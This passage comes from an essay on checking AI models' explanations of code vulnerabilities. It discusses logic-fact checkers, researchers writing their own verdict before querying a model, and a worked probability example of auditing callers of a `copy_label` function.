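useAfterFree(x) :- freed(x, a), used(x, b), a < b.
```

The last line is the rule that memory the program frees at one line and uses at a later one is a use-after-free. The facts satisfy it, so the checker would confirm the explanation even though line 6 frees nothing. Pooling facts from several conversions can make this worse. The check for uninitialised variables only tests whether some chain exists, and an extra fact, true or false, can complete a chain but never break one.

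In the uninitialised-variable test, the checker confirmed none of the explanations that the researchers had judged invalid. That is encouraging, but only 12 of the 100 explanations were invalid. Logical facts are most useful for finding a missing step in an explanation. A researcher still has to read line 6, or use a tool such as VERA, which compares some of a model's claims with the parsed source.

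### Deciding before asking

All the checks so far start from the model's answer. A researcher can also read the code and write down her own verdict, with a reason and a line number, before asking the model anything. She can then see where the model disagrees with her, and she has a record of any flaw she found that the model doesn't mention. This protects her against anchoring on the model's answer, but she has to read all the code herself, which is the work she hoped to save.

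The evidence for checking an explanation claim by claim is indirect. Tufano and colleagues' experiment on code review supports it, but the earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe suggests that making people think first can also make them miss right answers. Nobody seems to have tested the practice on professional vulnerability researchers.

SRLabs has made a version of it company policy. Its code audits start by hand, and it uses AI to navigate the code and, late in the audit, to run a narrow quality check. SRLabs argues that a team that runs the tools early and broadly spends its limited review time sorting their output before it understands the system. Experts also still decide severity and which rules the system must never break. This is plausible, but it is one firm's account of its own practice, with no figures comparing audits that start by hand with audits that start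 with AI.

Basque and colleagues' experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because reverse engineers who queried the model when they first saw a function did better. Nobody assigned them to query early, though, so part of the difference may reflect who they were. The participants also had a different task. They had to work out what 26 unfamiliar functions did, and an analyst can use an early summary to decide which functions deserve attention. A wrong summary of a Base64 decoder does little harm if she later reads the function. The invented overflows in that experiment came from asking the model to look for vulnerabilities.

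So the two findings probably don't conflict. A researcher can ask early what a function is for and which functions call it, but wait to ask whether it is safe until she has written her own answer. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat, because a summary such as "validates the label and stores it" already implies a judgment about safety. She can avoid some of this by asking what the function reads, writes and calls rather than what it ensures.

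### One hour, two claims

Suppose a researcher has an hour to check each of two answers from a model. One answer is that a remote client can overflow `name` in `set_name`. The other is that `copy_label` is safe because its callers validate the length.

Suppose one in five reports like this alarm is real, the rate Thacker saw before adding a validator. If a second model as good as his accepted the finding, the chance that it is real would rise from 20% to 40%, and she would still not know what to do with it. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that a test triggers 80% of real flaws and seems to trigger 0.5% of false ones. A crash would raise the chance from 20% to about 98%, and a failure to crash would lower it to about 5%. She should spend a minute confirming that the function and the `memcpy` line exist, then spend the hour on the test. A second model is worth using only if she has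 more alarms than she can test and needs to decide which to test first.

The assurance needs a different check. Say there is a 10% chance that `copy_label` is vulnerable. She could send the server overlong labels, but these would go through `handle_request`, the one route that has a check. Even if her tests had a 20% chance of hitting a flaw, a clean result would only lower the 10% to about 8%. If a search for callers has an 80% chance of exposing the flaw, finding no flaw would lower it to about 2%.

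She therefore starts with a text search for `copy_label`, which leads to `apply_config`. Searching for that leads to `handle_request` and `restore_backup`. Beside each route she writes the line that limits the length, or "none". She also looks for places where the program stores a pointer to any of these functions, which a text search for calls would miss. Meanwhile, she can give a fresh session the opposite task of naming a route to `copy_label` with no length check, with its file and line. She can verify any route it names in a minute, but if it names none, she has learned little and continues her own search.

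The researcher records "none" for `restore_backup` unless `read_config` limits the length, so she reads `read_config` in the version that the product ships. If it has no limit either, she has found a possible bug herself, and she spends the rest of the hour restoring a backup file that has a 40-byte label, with a sanitizer running. In a larger program, she might have time to read only nine of 27 routes in the hour. Her notes should then list those nine, because a colleague who finds only the word "safe" will not look at the other 18.
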